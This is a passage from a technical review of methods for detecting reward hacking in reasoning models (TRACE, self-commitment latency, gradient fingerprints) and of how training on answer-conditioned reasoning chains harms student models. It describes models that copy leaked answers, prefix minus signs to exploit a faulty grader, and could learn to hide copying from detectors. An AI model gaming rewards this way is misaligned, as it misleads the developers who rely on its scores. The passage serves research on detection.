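If r(f) is the average reward after a fraction f of the chain, the score is the integral of r(f) from f = 0 to f = 1. It is close to 1 when the model can earn the reward from the start, and close to 0 when it needs nearly the whole chain.

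Suppose the AIME question about number bases comes after the problem number 70, which is also its answer. The rewards in this table are invented.

| Share of chain kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Copying model | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

Each strip between two cuts is 0.2 wide, and its height is the average of the rewards at those cuts. The area is 0.2 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.30 for the honest model and 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 + 1) = 0.94 for the copying model. If the model's average area before training was 0.35, TRACE flags only the copying model.

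On the cube problem, the hacking model's chain of thought reached a wrong intermediate result, then switched to 24 at the end as if it had noticed an error. When forced to answer early, the model could give 24 long before the switch. Without 24 in the prompt, it subtracted 8 equilateral triangles from a total of 56 and answered 48.

The untrained model is a fairly generous baseline because it mostly earns rewards on the easiest problems, where it needs the least reasoning. A trained model that needs even less reasoning on harder problems is therefore suspicious. In the experiments, the score rose sharply when a model began to hack and stayed flat for the clean model. With GRPO, the training method used for DeepSeek-R1, the clean model's score fell. Neither the length of the reasoning chains nor a standard measure of how far a model has drifted from its starting point distinguished the hacking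 model from the clean one.

A tester who knows where the leaked answer is can replace it with a wrong one and see how the model responds. TRACE is useful when the leak's location is unknown, because it needs only the model, its responses and the reward.

### Compared with a model that reads the chain

An alternative is to have another model read the chain of thought and judge whether it solves the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and gave it a list of things to check, such as whether the steps follow logically and whether the response relies on outside information.

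They compared the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are copies) and recall (the share of all copies that the method flags). F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. In one mathematics setting, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on prompts that all contained the answer, then tested it on problems with and without the numbers. TRACE came close to an F1 of 1.0, while the 72-billion-parameter reader levelled off at about 0.7.

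Whether an F1 of 0.7 is good depends on what share of the responses are copies. If half are, a method that flags every response has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The reader, which relied mostly on logical errors in the text, may have done little better than that.

TRACE's near-perfect score also comes from an easy case, because every training prompt contained the leak and the model had learned to depend on it. In a more realistic test, only about 25% of the training data contained the leak, all of it from the Olympiad portion of Big-Math. TRACE's score still rose above 0.8, and the reader's stayed lower. On programming problems, where the prompt contained a full solution and an instruction not to use it, TRACE reached about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader stayed below 0.1.

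TRACE also worked where no answer had leaked but the grader was faulty. The researchers changed the grader to accept any negative number as well as the correct answer. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so a reader would notice almost nothing wrong. When forced to answer early, these models already gave negative numbers, so their TRACE scores were high.

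A larger reader helps only up to a point, since the 72-billion-parameter model did not do much better than one with 14 billion. The comparison between the reader and TRACE is not quite even, though, because the reader sees the text only once, while TRACE has access to the model that wrote it, the reward and many extra samples.

The researchers also used the scores to look for an unknown leak. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. It identified the problem numbers, which it failed to do when the groups came from the reader's verdicts. The result is less impressive because the researchers had already told the language model in its instructions that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, which someone investigating a real data set wouldn't know.

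### Early answers without a reference answer

TRACE requires the reward at every cut, so in mathematics it requires the reference answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, avoid this by comparing the early answers with the model's own final answer. Their main measure is the fraction of the chain after which at least four out of five forced answers match that final answer. In the invented example above, the honest model would score 1.0 and the copying model 0.

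They tested this on the first 50 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A compressed three-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each problem twice, once normally and once with a one-line hint stating the correct answer. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it, and latency was higher without the hint on 43 of the 50 problems. The AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.5 for chance, so a randomly chosen chain without the hint would have a higher latency than a randomly chosen chain with it about 88% of the time (counting ties as half).

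Wrong answers could have distorted the result, since a confused model tends to settle on an answer late whatever is in its prompt. But among the 40 problems the model got right both times, the AUROC rose to 0.931. The researchers had originally expected honest chains to show the model moving away from its eventual answer and back again, but that measure did no better than chance, at 0.520.

This was a much easier test than the one for TRACE. Shen and colleagues did not train the model to exploit anything, and the hint openly stated the answer and stayed in the prompt during the forced answers. A model will give the stated answer when forced to answer immediately, even if it would have worked through the problem honestly given room to reason. This model solved 40 of the 50 problems without a hint and 46 with one, so it probably didn't need the hint for most of them. Its forced answers show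 that the answer was available, but not that the chain of thought depended on it. The unlabelled problem numbers in Big-Math make a better test, because a model has to learn that the number is worth copying.

The measure failed in two kinds of cases. On easy problems, the model sometimes settled on an answer early both with and without the hint, which produced ties. In the four cases where the model got the answer wrong despite the hint, the median latency was 1.0, so these chains looked like honest reasoning. The measure has an advantage over TRACE when the leaked number is false. A model that copies that number earns no reward wherever its chain is cut, so TRACE would give it a score of 0, but the measure would still detect the model's early agreement with its own wrong answer.

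### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues look for traces of copying in the model's parameters. For any response, they can calculate a gradient, which describes how each parameter would have to change to make that response more likely. They reason that a copied response and one produced without copying would require different changes, even if the texts look alike.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the method uses a smaller one. It attaches small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to the five layers of the network that transform their input the most, and calculates the gradient for the adapters alone. It then compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scales the result to a fixed length to produce the gradient fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. GPT-5.3, standing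 in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses closest to the centre of each group to decide which group contains the copies. The method scores any other response by its distance from the two centres.

On the Big-Math problems with disguised answers, the fingerprints reached an F1 of 0.77 after 5 training steps, 0.76 after 10 and 0.67 after 15. In the early steps, TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the 72-billion-parameter reader 0.43. Conditions were harder for TRACE than with a fully trained copier, because the model was copying only some of the time. A program that clustered the model's internal activations instead of its gradients scored 0.65 and 0.66 at the first two checkpoints, so a simpler method may capture much of the signal. Response length was not a useful clue, since copied responses averaged 1,538 characters at step 5 and the others 1,461.

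At step 20, the F1 fell to 0.16. By then, 92% of responses were copies, and the clustering method tends to look for groups of more equal size. Even so, 0.16 is strangely low, because flagging half of all responses at random would give an F1 of about 0.65 for detecting copies. The researchers may have calculated F1 for the honest responses instead. That would also make the early scores less impressive, because honest responses were the majority in one of their counts for step 5 (261, against 109 copies).

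Both groups were also quite mixed. At step 10, 82% of the responses in the "honest" group passed the wrong-answer control, but so did 34% of those in the other group. GPT-5.3 could identify the better group but overestimated its share of honest responses, especially on code. At one checkpoint, it judged every response sampled from the better group to be honest, but only about 55% of that group passed the control. On multiple-choice logic problems, where models can earn rewards by guessing, a third cluster appeared later in training and reduced the accuracy of a method that assumes two.

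In a more practical test, the researchers examined whether a detector can help repair a model. They stopped training before copying became dominant, sampled responses from that checkpoint and kept those with correct answers. They then used different methods to discard suspected copies and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

| Model | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|
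| Trained on with the leak | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Checkpoint before repair | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Repaired, random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Repaired, TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Repaired, gradient fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |

In mathematics, the fingerprints' advantage over TRACE is about nine of the 440 test problems, which could easily be chance. The selected training data differed more clearly: 88% of the responses chosen by fingerprints passed the wrong-answer control, compared with 71% for TRACE. On code, selecting responses at random or by TRACE left the model worse than before. The best repair recovered only part of what clean training would have achieved.

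### When honest models settle early

TRACE and self-commitment latency are both based on the assumption that copying takes less reasoning than solving. Some direct evidence supports this. The models in the Big-Math experiment took longer to start hacking when the leaked answer required a calculation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents playing a word game used a hidden solution file less often as it became harder to reach, and two of the five models, which had used it every time, stopped using it entirely once reaching it took any effort.

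But the reverse inference, that a model which reasons little is copying, is much weaker. Lanham and colleagues planted no answers, yet the chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of easy questions, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems. Larger models answered earlier, as did models given simpler sums.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in modern reasoning models in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its internal activations, and compared them with a model that predicted it from the chain so far. On MMLU, which largely tests recall, the probes were much more accurate than the reader from the beginning. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or more and never fell below that, even though R1's chain continued as if the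 answer were still undecided. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes and the reader improved at almost the same rate. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models typically settle on an answer well before they stop writing, and that cutting the chain at that point can shorten it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

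An honest response to an easy problem might therefore earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 at the six cuts in the invented example. Its TRACE score would be 0.88, almost as high as the copying model's 0.94. Comparing a model with its earlier self corrects for problems that were easy all along, but not for hard problems that successful training has made easier. The flat scores of the clean models suggest that this wasn't a serious difficulty in the Big-Math experiments. However, those models were small, and a large model might improve enough to answer many problems immediately. It might also learn to write more after it has solved the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring such changes on problems known to contain no leak and adjusting the threshold, but they did not test this.

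Models also give memorised answers early. In *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen mathematics model that was allowed no reasoning answered 49.3% of a sample of problems from its training data but only 31.3% of matching problems with different numbers. Such memorisation is also a leak, but searching the prompts would not reveal it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found in experiments that rewarded incorrect answers that reinforcement learning can make memorised answers more prominent.

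Memorisation is also a problem for TRACE's baseline, which assumes that the model isn't hacking before training. A model that has already memorised many of the answers, or already copies hints from its prompt, starts with a high score, which makes further hacking harder to detect. The assumption is risky for public mathematics problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a model given only the first 40% of each question could recover 39.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used test.

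If developers used these scores in training to penalise responses that settle on an answer too early, Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that the model would learn to reveal the copied answer only after the full chain of thought, which would hide the copying from TRACE as well. A safer use of planted answers is to train models under conditions where copying is unmistakable. The environment in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) puts a wrong answer in half of its multiple-choice prompts and rewards the model for giving it. A model can't earn those rewards by solving the problem, so researchers can test a detector on it without guessing which responses were honest.

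## Training on reasoning written toward a known answer

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the leaked answer was in the student's own prompt. An answer can also harm a student that never sees it, if the student trains on examples that a model wrote with access to the answer.

Much of this practice goes back to STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on explanations it had written itself, in a loop:

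1. The model attempts every training problem, writing a chain of thought before each answer.
2. A filter keeps the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks for a chain in the same style. The filter keeps these chains too if they reach the answer.
4. The program deletes the answer from those prompts and fine-tunes the original model on all the chains it has kept.
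5. The improved model starts again at step 1.

Without step 3, the model learns nothing from the problems it fails, and progress eventually stops. Because of the deletion in step 4, the model trains on the new chains as if it had produced them unaided.

The original evidence that this helps with mathematics was thin. With GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, step 3 raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge from 68.8% to 72.5% and sped up learning to add long numbers. On GSM8K word problems, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, a gain of about eight test problems, and the run with step 3 had also trained for ten more rounds.

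Models are much better now, but developers still have a reason to show them answers. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 attempts per problem from Qwen3-32B on the 2025 AIME and found that it failed every attempt on about 13% of the hard problems. A pipeline that trains only on unaided successes discards these problems, although a student model might learn the most from them.

### What a correctness filter lets through

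When a model works without the answer, passing the filter is good evidence of sound reasoning, because a muddled argument seldom ends in the right three digits. Suppose that half of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 2% of the time. About 98% of the chains that pass are then sound. If the answer is in the prompt, the model can copy it at the end of any chain. Both kinds pass almost every time, and the filtered set is still only half sound. (These numbers are invented.)

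In one of Zelikman and colleagues' runs, the model had to say where Billy might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which was the stored answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chain of reasoning that reaches 36 on the grounds that the reference answer is 36. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data* (2023), showing the model the answer substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

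A model that generates reasoning chains for training can score much higher when it is shown the answer. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026), a model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2% on the 2024 AIME, and from 67.5% to 98.3% on the 2025 contest, when its prompt included a worked solution and the final answer. A student model trained on such chains has to take the test without the solution or answer, and its score can fall.

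### The same problems with and without the answer

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues measured the effect on the student. They used Qwen3-8B to write chains of thought for a set of mathematics problems under two prompts. One showed only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They sampled two chains per problem under each prompt, kept the first correct one, and used only the 935 problems that had a correct chain under both prompts. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind chains and another on the answer-conditioned chains, with identical settings, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Neither student's prompts included the answer, in training or in the test.

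| Test | Student of answer-blind chains | Student of answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The model already scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on answer-blind chains brought no measurable improvement there. Training on answer-conditioned chains made it much worse. On the AIME, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains solved 16 or 17 fewer of the 60 problems in every run.

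The comparison is unusually clean, but it used problems that the model could already solve without seeing the answer, so developers would have no reason to show it. A separate test was closer to STaR. Lee and colleagues trained one student on correct answer-blind chains alone, and another on the same chains plus answer-conditioned ones for the problems that the model had failed. The added chains made up 45.8% of the second set. Leaving out the failed problems worked better, with accuracy on MATH-500 of 95.2%, compared with 91.2% when the added chains were included. In a similar test with a DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.7% with the added chains. These losses are far smaller than 16 points and are probably a better guide to how much accuracy is lost in practice.

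Length could have explained the main result, because chains written with the answer in view were shorter (a median of about 18,200 characters, compared with 24,700 for answer-blind chains). To test this, the researchers cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer in place, and trained another student, which scored 95.0%.

### The answer-first rate

The two sets of chains differed most visibly in where the answer first appeared. Lee and colleagues call a chain answer-first if it states the correct answer within the first 20% of its reasoning. If pos(c) is the position of the first mention in chain c, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the answer-first rate of a set of chains C is

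AFR(C) = (number of chains in C with pos(c) < 0.2) / (number of chains in C).

In a 3,702-token chain on the AIME question about number bases, the number 70 would have to appear within roughly the first 740 tokens. The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind chains and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones.

A single early mention of the answer is weak evidence that a chain was written toward it, since more than a quarter of the chains generated without the answer also mentioned it early. The rate of early mentions is useful for comparing two sets of chains for the same problems.

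### The request and the answer

The harmful prompt included both the answer and an instruction to reach it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction.

| Prompt used to write the chains | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive first and state the answer only at the end | 90.7% |
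| Answer shown, neutral "final-check" instruction | 93.7% |
| Answer shown, neutral "out-of-band" instruction | 94.3% |
| No answer shown | 95.1% |

The request caused most of the drop in score, and the mere presence of the answer lowered the score by about a point. The effect of seeing the answer may be closer to two points, because the researchers trained the two neutral students with a memory-saving method, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in a single run.

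The derive-first instruction is useful to a developer who can't avoid showing the answer. Lee and colleagues say it restores about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, though in their scores it restores 11.8 of 16.2 points, or 73%. It also lowered the answer-first rate to 36.0%, about halfway between the rates for the two original sets.

There is some evidence against relying on such instructions. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* tested a similar instruction not to reveal the answer until the end. The researchers measured how strongly the answer influenced the writing by comparing the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in its prompt. The instruction slightly reduced the number of words the chains shared with the answer, but the answer's influence rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on a normalised scale. The researchers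 suspect that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it, much as people told not to think of a white bear find it harder to forget.

Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME before training on such chains, 33.3% after training on chains from a plain prompt, and 35.0% after training on chains from the prompt that hid the answer. These figures look even worse than Lee and colleagues', but they don't isolate the effect of seeing the answer. The training data were chat requests with whole responses as the "answers", and the researchers didn't test a model trained on answer-blind chains on the AIME, so the drop may come largely from the change of subject. They did make that comparison on a chat benchmark, where the model trained on answer-blind chains scored only slightly higher, 45.2 to 44.0.

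As a remedy, the researchers had the model first write a skeleton of the argument without values ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5") and then fill it in. A student model whose teacher was trained to do this scored 44.2% on the AIME, which was better than the result from hiding the answer but still well below the untrained model's score.

### Early and late answers

To test whether stating the answer early is what harms the student, Lee and colleagues divided the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a separate student on each group. If early answers cause the harm, the student trained on the first group should perform worse.

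The groups might also differ in their problems, since easy problems are more likely to produce an early answer. The researchers therefore trained two more students on the answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems. Subtracting the gap between these two students from the gap between the two answer-conditioned students (a difference-in-differences) removes the effect of the problems themselves.

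The main table of results gives 64.2% for the early group and 86.2% for the late group, with answer-blind counterparts at 94.0% and 94.8%. The losses are 29.8 and 8.6 points, and the difference between them is 21.2. Yet the table reports a difference-in-differences of 16.9. The discrepancy arises because the four accuracies come from one training run, while 16.9 is an average over three:

| | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 7777 | Mean |
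|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 64.2% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Late group | 86.2% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Gap, in points | 22.0 | 13.2 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Subtracting the answer-blind gap of 0.8 from 17.7 gives 16.9. The researchers apparently measured the answer-blind gap with only one seed and used it for all three. The average over the three seeds is the better estimate. The researchers also write that the early chains reduced accuracy about 3.5 times as much as the late ones, which is true for seed 42, but the average losses over the three runs are 26.7 and 9.7 points, a ratio of about 2.7.

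In a further test, the researchers deleted from each early chain the one line that first stated the answer, a median of 302 characters or 1.4% of the chain. A student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, up from 64.2%. The comparison uses the seed with the worst original score, but the gain is too large for that to explain it. The rest of each chain was still written by a model that could see the answer, yet it did comparatively little harm. The student's lower original score seems to have come mainly from learning to state an answer before working it out, and less from subtler effects of reasoning backwards.

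An experiment in medicine also found a harmful phrase that a filter could remove. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, had an eight-billion-parameter teacher explain 18,388 cases with the correct diagnosis in its prompt. Its reasoning chains often contained a phrase such as "the ground truth is nemaline myopathy". A small student trained on these chains wrote such a phrase in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, although it wasn't given the diagnosis, and named the wrong disease in 89.1% of them.

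The student's accuracy was 2.7% on cases where the phrase named a wrong disease and 20.5% on cases without the phrase. After Singh and colleagues deleted the phrases from the training data, accuracy on the wrong-disease cases rose by about 8 points, so more than half of the gap probably arose because those cases were harder. Overall accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%.

### Students that don't finish

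In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains learned to answer early. Its answer-first rate on MATH-500, now measured against whatever answer it eventually gave, was 48.7%, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind chains. The gap was 9.4 points on problems that both students and the untrained model had solved. Part of the gap is due to response length, because the measure covers the first 20% of each response, which is more text when the response is longer. Counting mentions within a fixed number of characters instead shrank the gap to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

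The student trained on the shorter chains wrote about 29% more in the test than the other student. On 7.4% of problems, it gave no answer that the grader could extract within the limit of 32,768 tokens, against 0.4% for the other student. With a four-billion-parameter model, the figures were 12.6% and 1.8%. Lee and colleagues attribute both the longer responses and the missing answers to the student having learned from chains written toward a known answer and never having learned to search for an unknown one.

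Running out of room to answer explains only part of the loss. On problems where both eight-billion-parameter students gave an answer, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains still scored 9.5, 9.1 and 7.3 points lower in the three runs.

### Where the penalty disappeared

The penalty also appeared in programming, where the answer was a reference solution and the filter kept only programs that passed their tests. On MBPP+, a test of short Python programs, the students passed 68.3% and 58.8% of problems.

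The harm did not appear on multiple-choice questions. The students scored 54.8% and 54.0% on a sample of MMLU. On GPQA-Diamond they scored 37.6% and 40.2%, with the student trained on answer-conditioned chains slightly ahead. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks whose answers require a derivation, since a model only has to select an option on a multiple-choice test.

I would not put much weight on this yet. Many GPQA-Diamond questions need a calculation. The untrained Qwen3-8B also scored only 41.9% here, while *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* reports 58.1% for the same model. If the test set-up kept the models from reasoning at full length, it could have hidden a difference in how well they reason.

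### Two meanings of the same formula

Lee and colleagues explain the harm as a mismatch between two probability distributions. During a test, the student has only the question, so it samples its chain from P(chain | question). The answer-conditioned chains came from P(chain | question, answer). A model that has been shown the answer to the AIME question, 70, might begin by writing that the bases must add up to 70, which it would be very unlikely to write without the answer. Fine-tuning on these chains makes the student more likely to write such sentences when it has only the question. On a new problem, it then commits early to a guessed number. The results fit this account. The student stated its eventual answer early in 74.2% of its wrong responses, compared with 44.7% of its correct ones.

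The notation hides a distinction, however. By Bayes' rule, which *RAVR* (2025) applies to chains of thought,

P(chain | question, answer) = P(answer | question, chain) × P(chain | question) / P(answer | question).

If a chain fully determines its final answer, the first term on the right is 1 for chains that reach the answer and 0 for all others. The formula then describes the model's own unaided chains with the wrong ones removed. A developer can sample from this distribution, called the posterior, by letting the model work without seeing the answer and discarding the chains that miss it. Lee and colleagues produced their answer-blind chains this way. The harmful chains came from a different distribution, which consists of what the model writes when its prompt includes the answer and asks for reasoning that reaches it.

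Suppose a model solves a problem by a sound method 9% of the time, reaches the right answer by a lucky mistake 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. In the posterior, which includes only the chains that reach the right answer, 90% of chains are sound and 10% are lucky. If the same model is given the answer in its prompt, it might instead open with the answer 80% of the time, although it would almost never do so unaided. The rules of probability don't require the chains it writes from that prompt to match the posterior.

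The distinction matters for arguments that chains guided by the answer are better. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves that chains from the posterior are on average at least as useful as unguided ones, provided that useful chains are not less likely to be correct. If L is a chain's chance of reaching the answer and S its usefulness, the average usefulness under the posterior is

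E[L·S] / E[L] = E[S] + Cov(L, S) / E[L],

which is at least E[S] whenever the covariance isn't negative. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover chains from a prompt that only approximates the posterior. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind, which asks the model to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps" from the question to its correct answer. That is close to the request that did most of the damage in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

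### TRICE

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues at Google (2023) had already treated the problem as one of inference in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. They aimed to maximise the probability that a model gives the right answer, summed over every chain that might lead to it. The direction in which to change the model's parameters is then the average of ∇ log P(chain | question) over chains from the posterior, which is the distribution of chains given the question and the right answer. Sampling from the posterior is hard in practice when the model rarely answers correctly.

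TRICE keeps one reasoning chain in memory for each training problem. The first chain comes from a prompt that may include the answer. Each time training returns to the problem, the current model writes a new chain without seeing the answer, and this chain replaces the old one only if it is correct. The model trains on whichever correct chain is in memory, so it uses a chain written with the answer only until it produces a correct one without it, which takes 1 / P(answer | question) visits on average.

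This works well on moderately difficult problems. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, the stopgap lasts for about ten visits, but if it solves the problem one time in ten thousand, the stopgap will probably still be in use when training ends. The correction is therefore weakest on the hardest problems, where developers most want to show the answer.

Phan and colleagues also tried keeping the answer-conditioned chains and weighting each one by its probability without the answer divided by its probability with it. In principle this is the right correction, because a sentence that only makes sense to someone who knows the answer gets a low weight. But short chains tended to get higher weights, so the model that wrote the chains sometimes learned to write nothing. When the researchers prevented this, it learned to write as it would without the answer and then insert the correct result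 at the end. Its writing diverged from unaided writing by 0.61 nats (a unit of information) before the final-answer section and by 42.5 nats within it. The researchers concluded that the model was copying the answer rather than reasoning backwards from it.

On GSM8K, a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned with TRICE scored 74.7%, compared with 53.5% for STaR. Plain sampling and filtering, which doesn't show the model the answers, scored 77.9%. On a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, TRICE scored 72.8%, compared with 64.6% for sampling and filtering and 62.0% for STaR. STaR differs from TRICE in other ways, such as training repeatedly on one fixed set of chains, so these scores don't show how much of the gap between them came from the answers in STaR's prompts.

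### Screening teachers before training

Some models are much more likely than others to state the answer first when they can see it. Lee and colleagues measured this tendency as the answer-first rate with the answer shown minus the rate without it. A developer can calculate this difference from a small sample of a candidate teacher's chains, without training a student. Across eight models from four families, its correlation with the student's later loss of accuracy was 0.96. The difference ranged from −0.2 points for a DeepSeek model based on Llama, whose student lost 1.2 points, to 26.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose student lost 29.8.

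The researchers made four predictions before evaluating the corresponding students. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points and observed 17.6. The largest error was for Qwen3-1.7B, where they predicted a loss of 24.4 points. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. They left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell below 5% accuracy and wrote in endless loops.

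In most of these tests, each model learned from its own reasoning chains, so the results could have reflected a weakness in the model being trained. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on chains from other model families. Answer-conditioned chains lowered its score by 14.8 points when Llama-Nemotron wrote them and by 10.2 when GLM-Z1-9B did, so much of the harm comes from the data. The results were less stable when Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B's chains, with losses of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs.

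### Using the answer on problems the model can't solve

None of this helps with a problem that the model never solves unaided, because there are no correct answer-blind chains to prefer. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that answer-conditioned chains are valuable for such problems. During reinforcement learning, they have the model write a chain with the answer in view, add it to the model's failed attempts, and treat it as a success. They argue that a good training example should be fairly likely under the current model and should make the correct answer more likely. A chain the model writes with the answer in view is more likely under the model than an expert's solution, and it makes the correct answer more likely than the model's failed attempts do. Their method outperformed training on expert solutions on the hardest level of the MATH problems. That result doesn't conflict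 with the finding of Lee and colleagues, who compared answer-conditioned chains with correct unaided ones.

Zhang and colleagues try to show the teacher model as little as possible. In HEAL, the teacher first attempts the problem alone. A program finds the step in the first third of the attempt where the teacher's uncertainty jumps the most, goes back one step, and gives a hint there, which keeps the teacher's own opening. To catch reasoning that was forced to reach the answer, a second program divides how surprising each step is by how uncertain the answer remains after it. This ratio is high when an unexpected step makes the answer obvious. The program ignores the last two steps, where stating the answer is normal, and discards the chains whose ratios peak highest, for example the top 20%.

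Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, went further and trained the teacher to write explanations that make sense without the answer. Their teacher sees both the question and the solution. It earns a reward when its explanation makes a student model assign the solution a higher probability, and a penalty when the explanation contains text that a student given only the question would find improbable. The reward alone would favour repeating the solution. The penalty discourages this, because a student that hasn't seen the solution would assign it a low probability at that point. The penalty acts directly on the mismatch between the distributions with and without the solution. It includes the largest mismatch in the explanation as well as the average, so a long explanation doesn't dilute the effect of one unexplained leap.

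Cetin and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter teacher explain the solutions to about 17,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on these explanations scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME. A student trained on an existing data set of reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 63.3%. With 1,000 training examples, the scores were 60.0% and 46.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so these gaps are one problem and four problems. The experiment shows that a teacher can see the solution and still produce good training data. But the two data sets came from different teachers, so it doesn't show whether seeing the solution made the data better.

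## Teacher models that see the worked solution

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student writes its own attempt from the problem alone instead of copying answer-conditioned chains. The teacher is a copy of the same model that is also given the worked solution. At every point in the student's attempt, the teacher computes probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

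*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied this to contest mathematics. Its example problem is to find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution (f′(x) = 6x + 2, so f′(2) = 14) and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The training program then places the student's attempt after the teacher's prompt, as if the teacher had written it, and reads off the probabilities the teacher assigns to that text, so the teacher never writes anything itself.

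### The loss

Let x be the problem, y* the worked solution and ŷ the student's attempt, which has N tokens. Write p_S for the student's distribution over the next token and p_T for the teacher's. The loss for one attempt is

L = (1/N) · Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ before n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ before n) ).

At each token n of the attempt, the program compares the two distributions given everything the student has written so far, then averages the gaps across tokens. Training lowers this average over many problems by adjusting only the student. Zhao and colleagues kept the teacher fixed at the model's starting parameters. They measured the gap, D, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every possible next token v. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

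Suppose a student working on the AIME question about number bases has written "b + 7 must be a" and gives probability 0.5 each to "divisor" and "multiple". The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The gap is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and training makes the student more likely to write "divisor". This helps because the student can work out without the solution that b + 7 divides 56.

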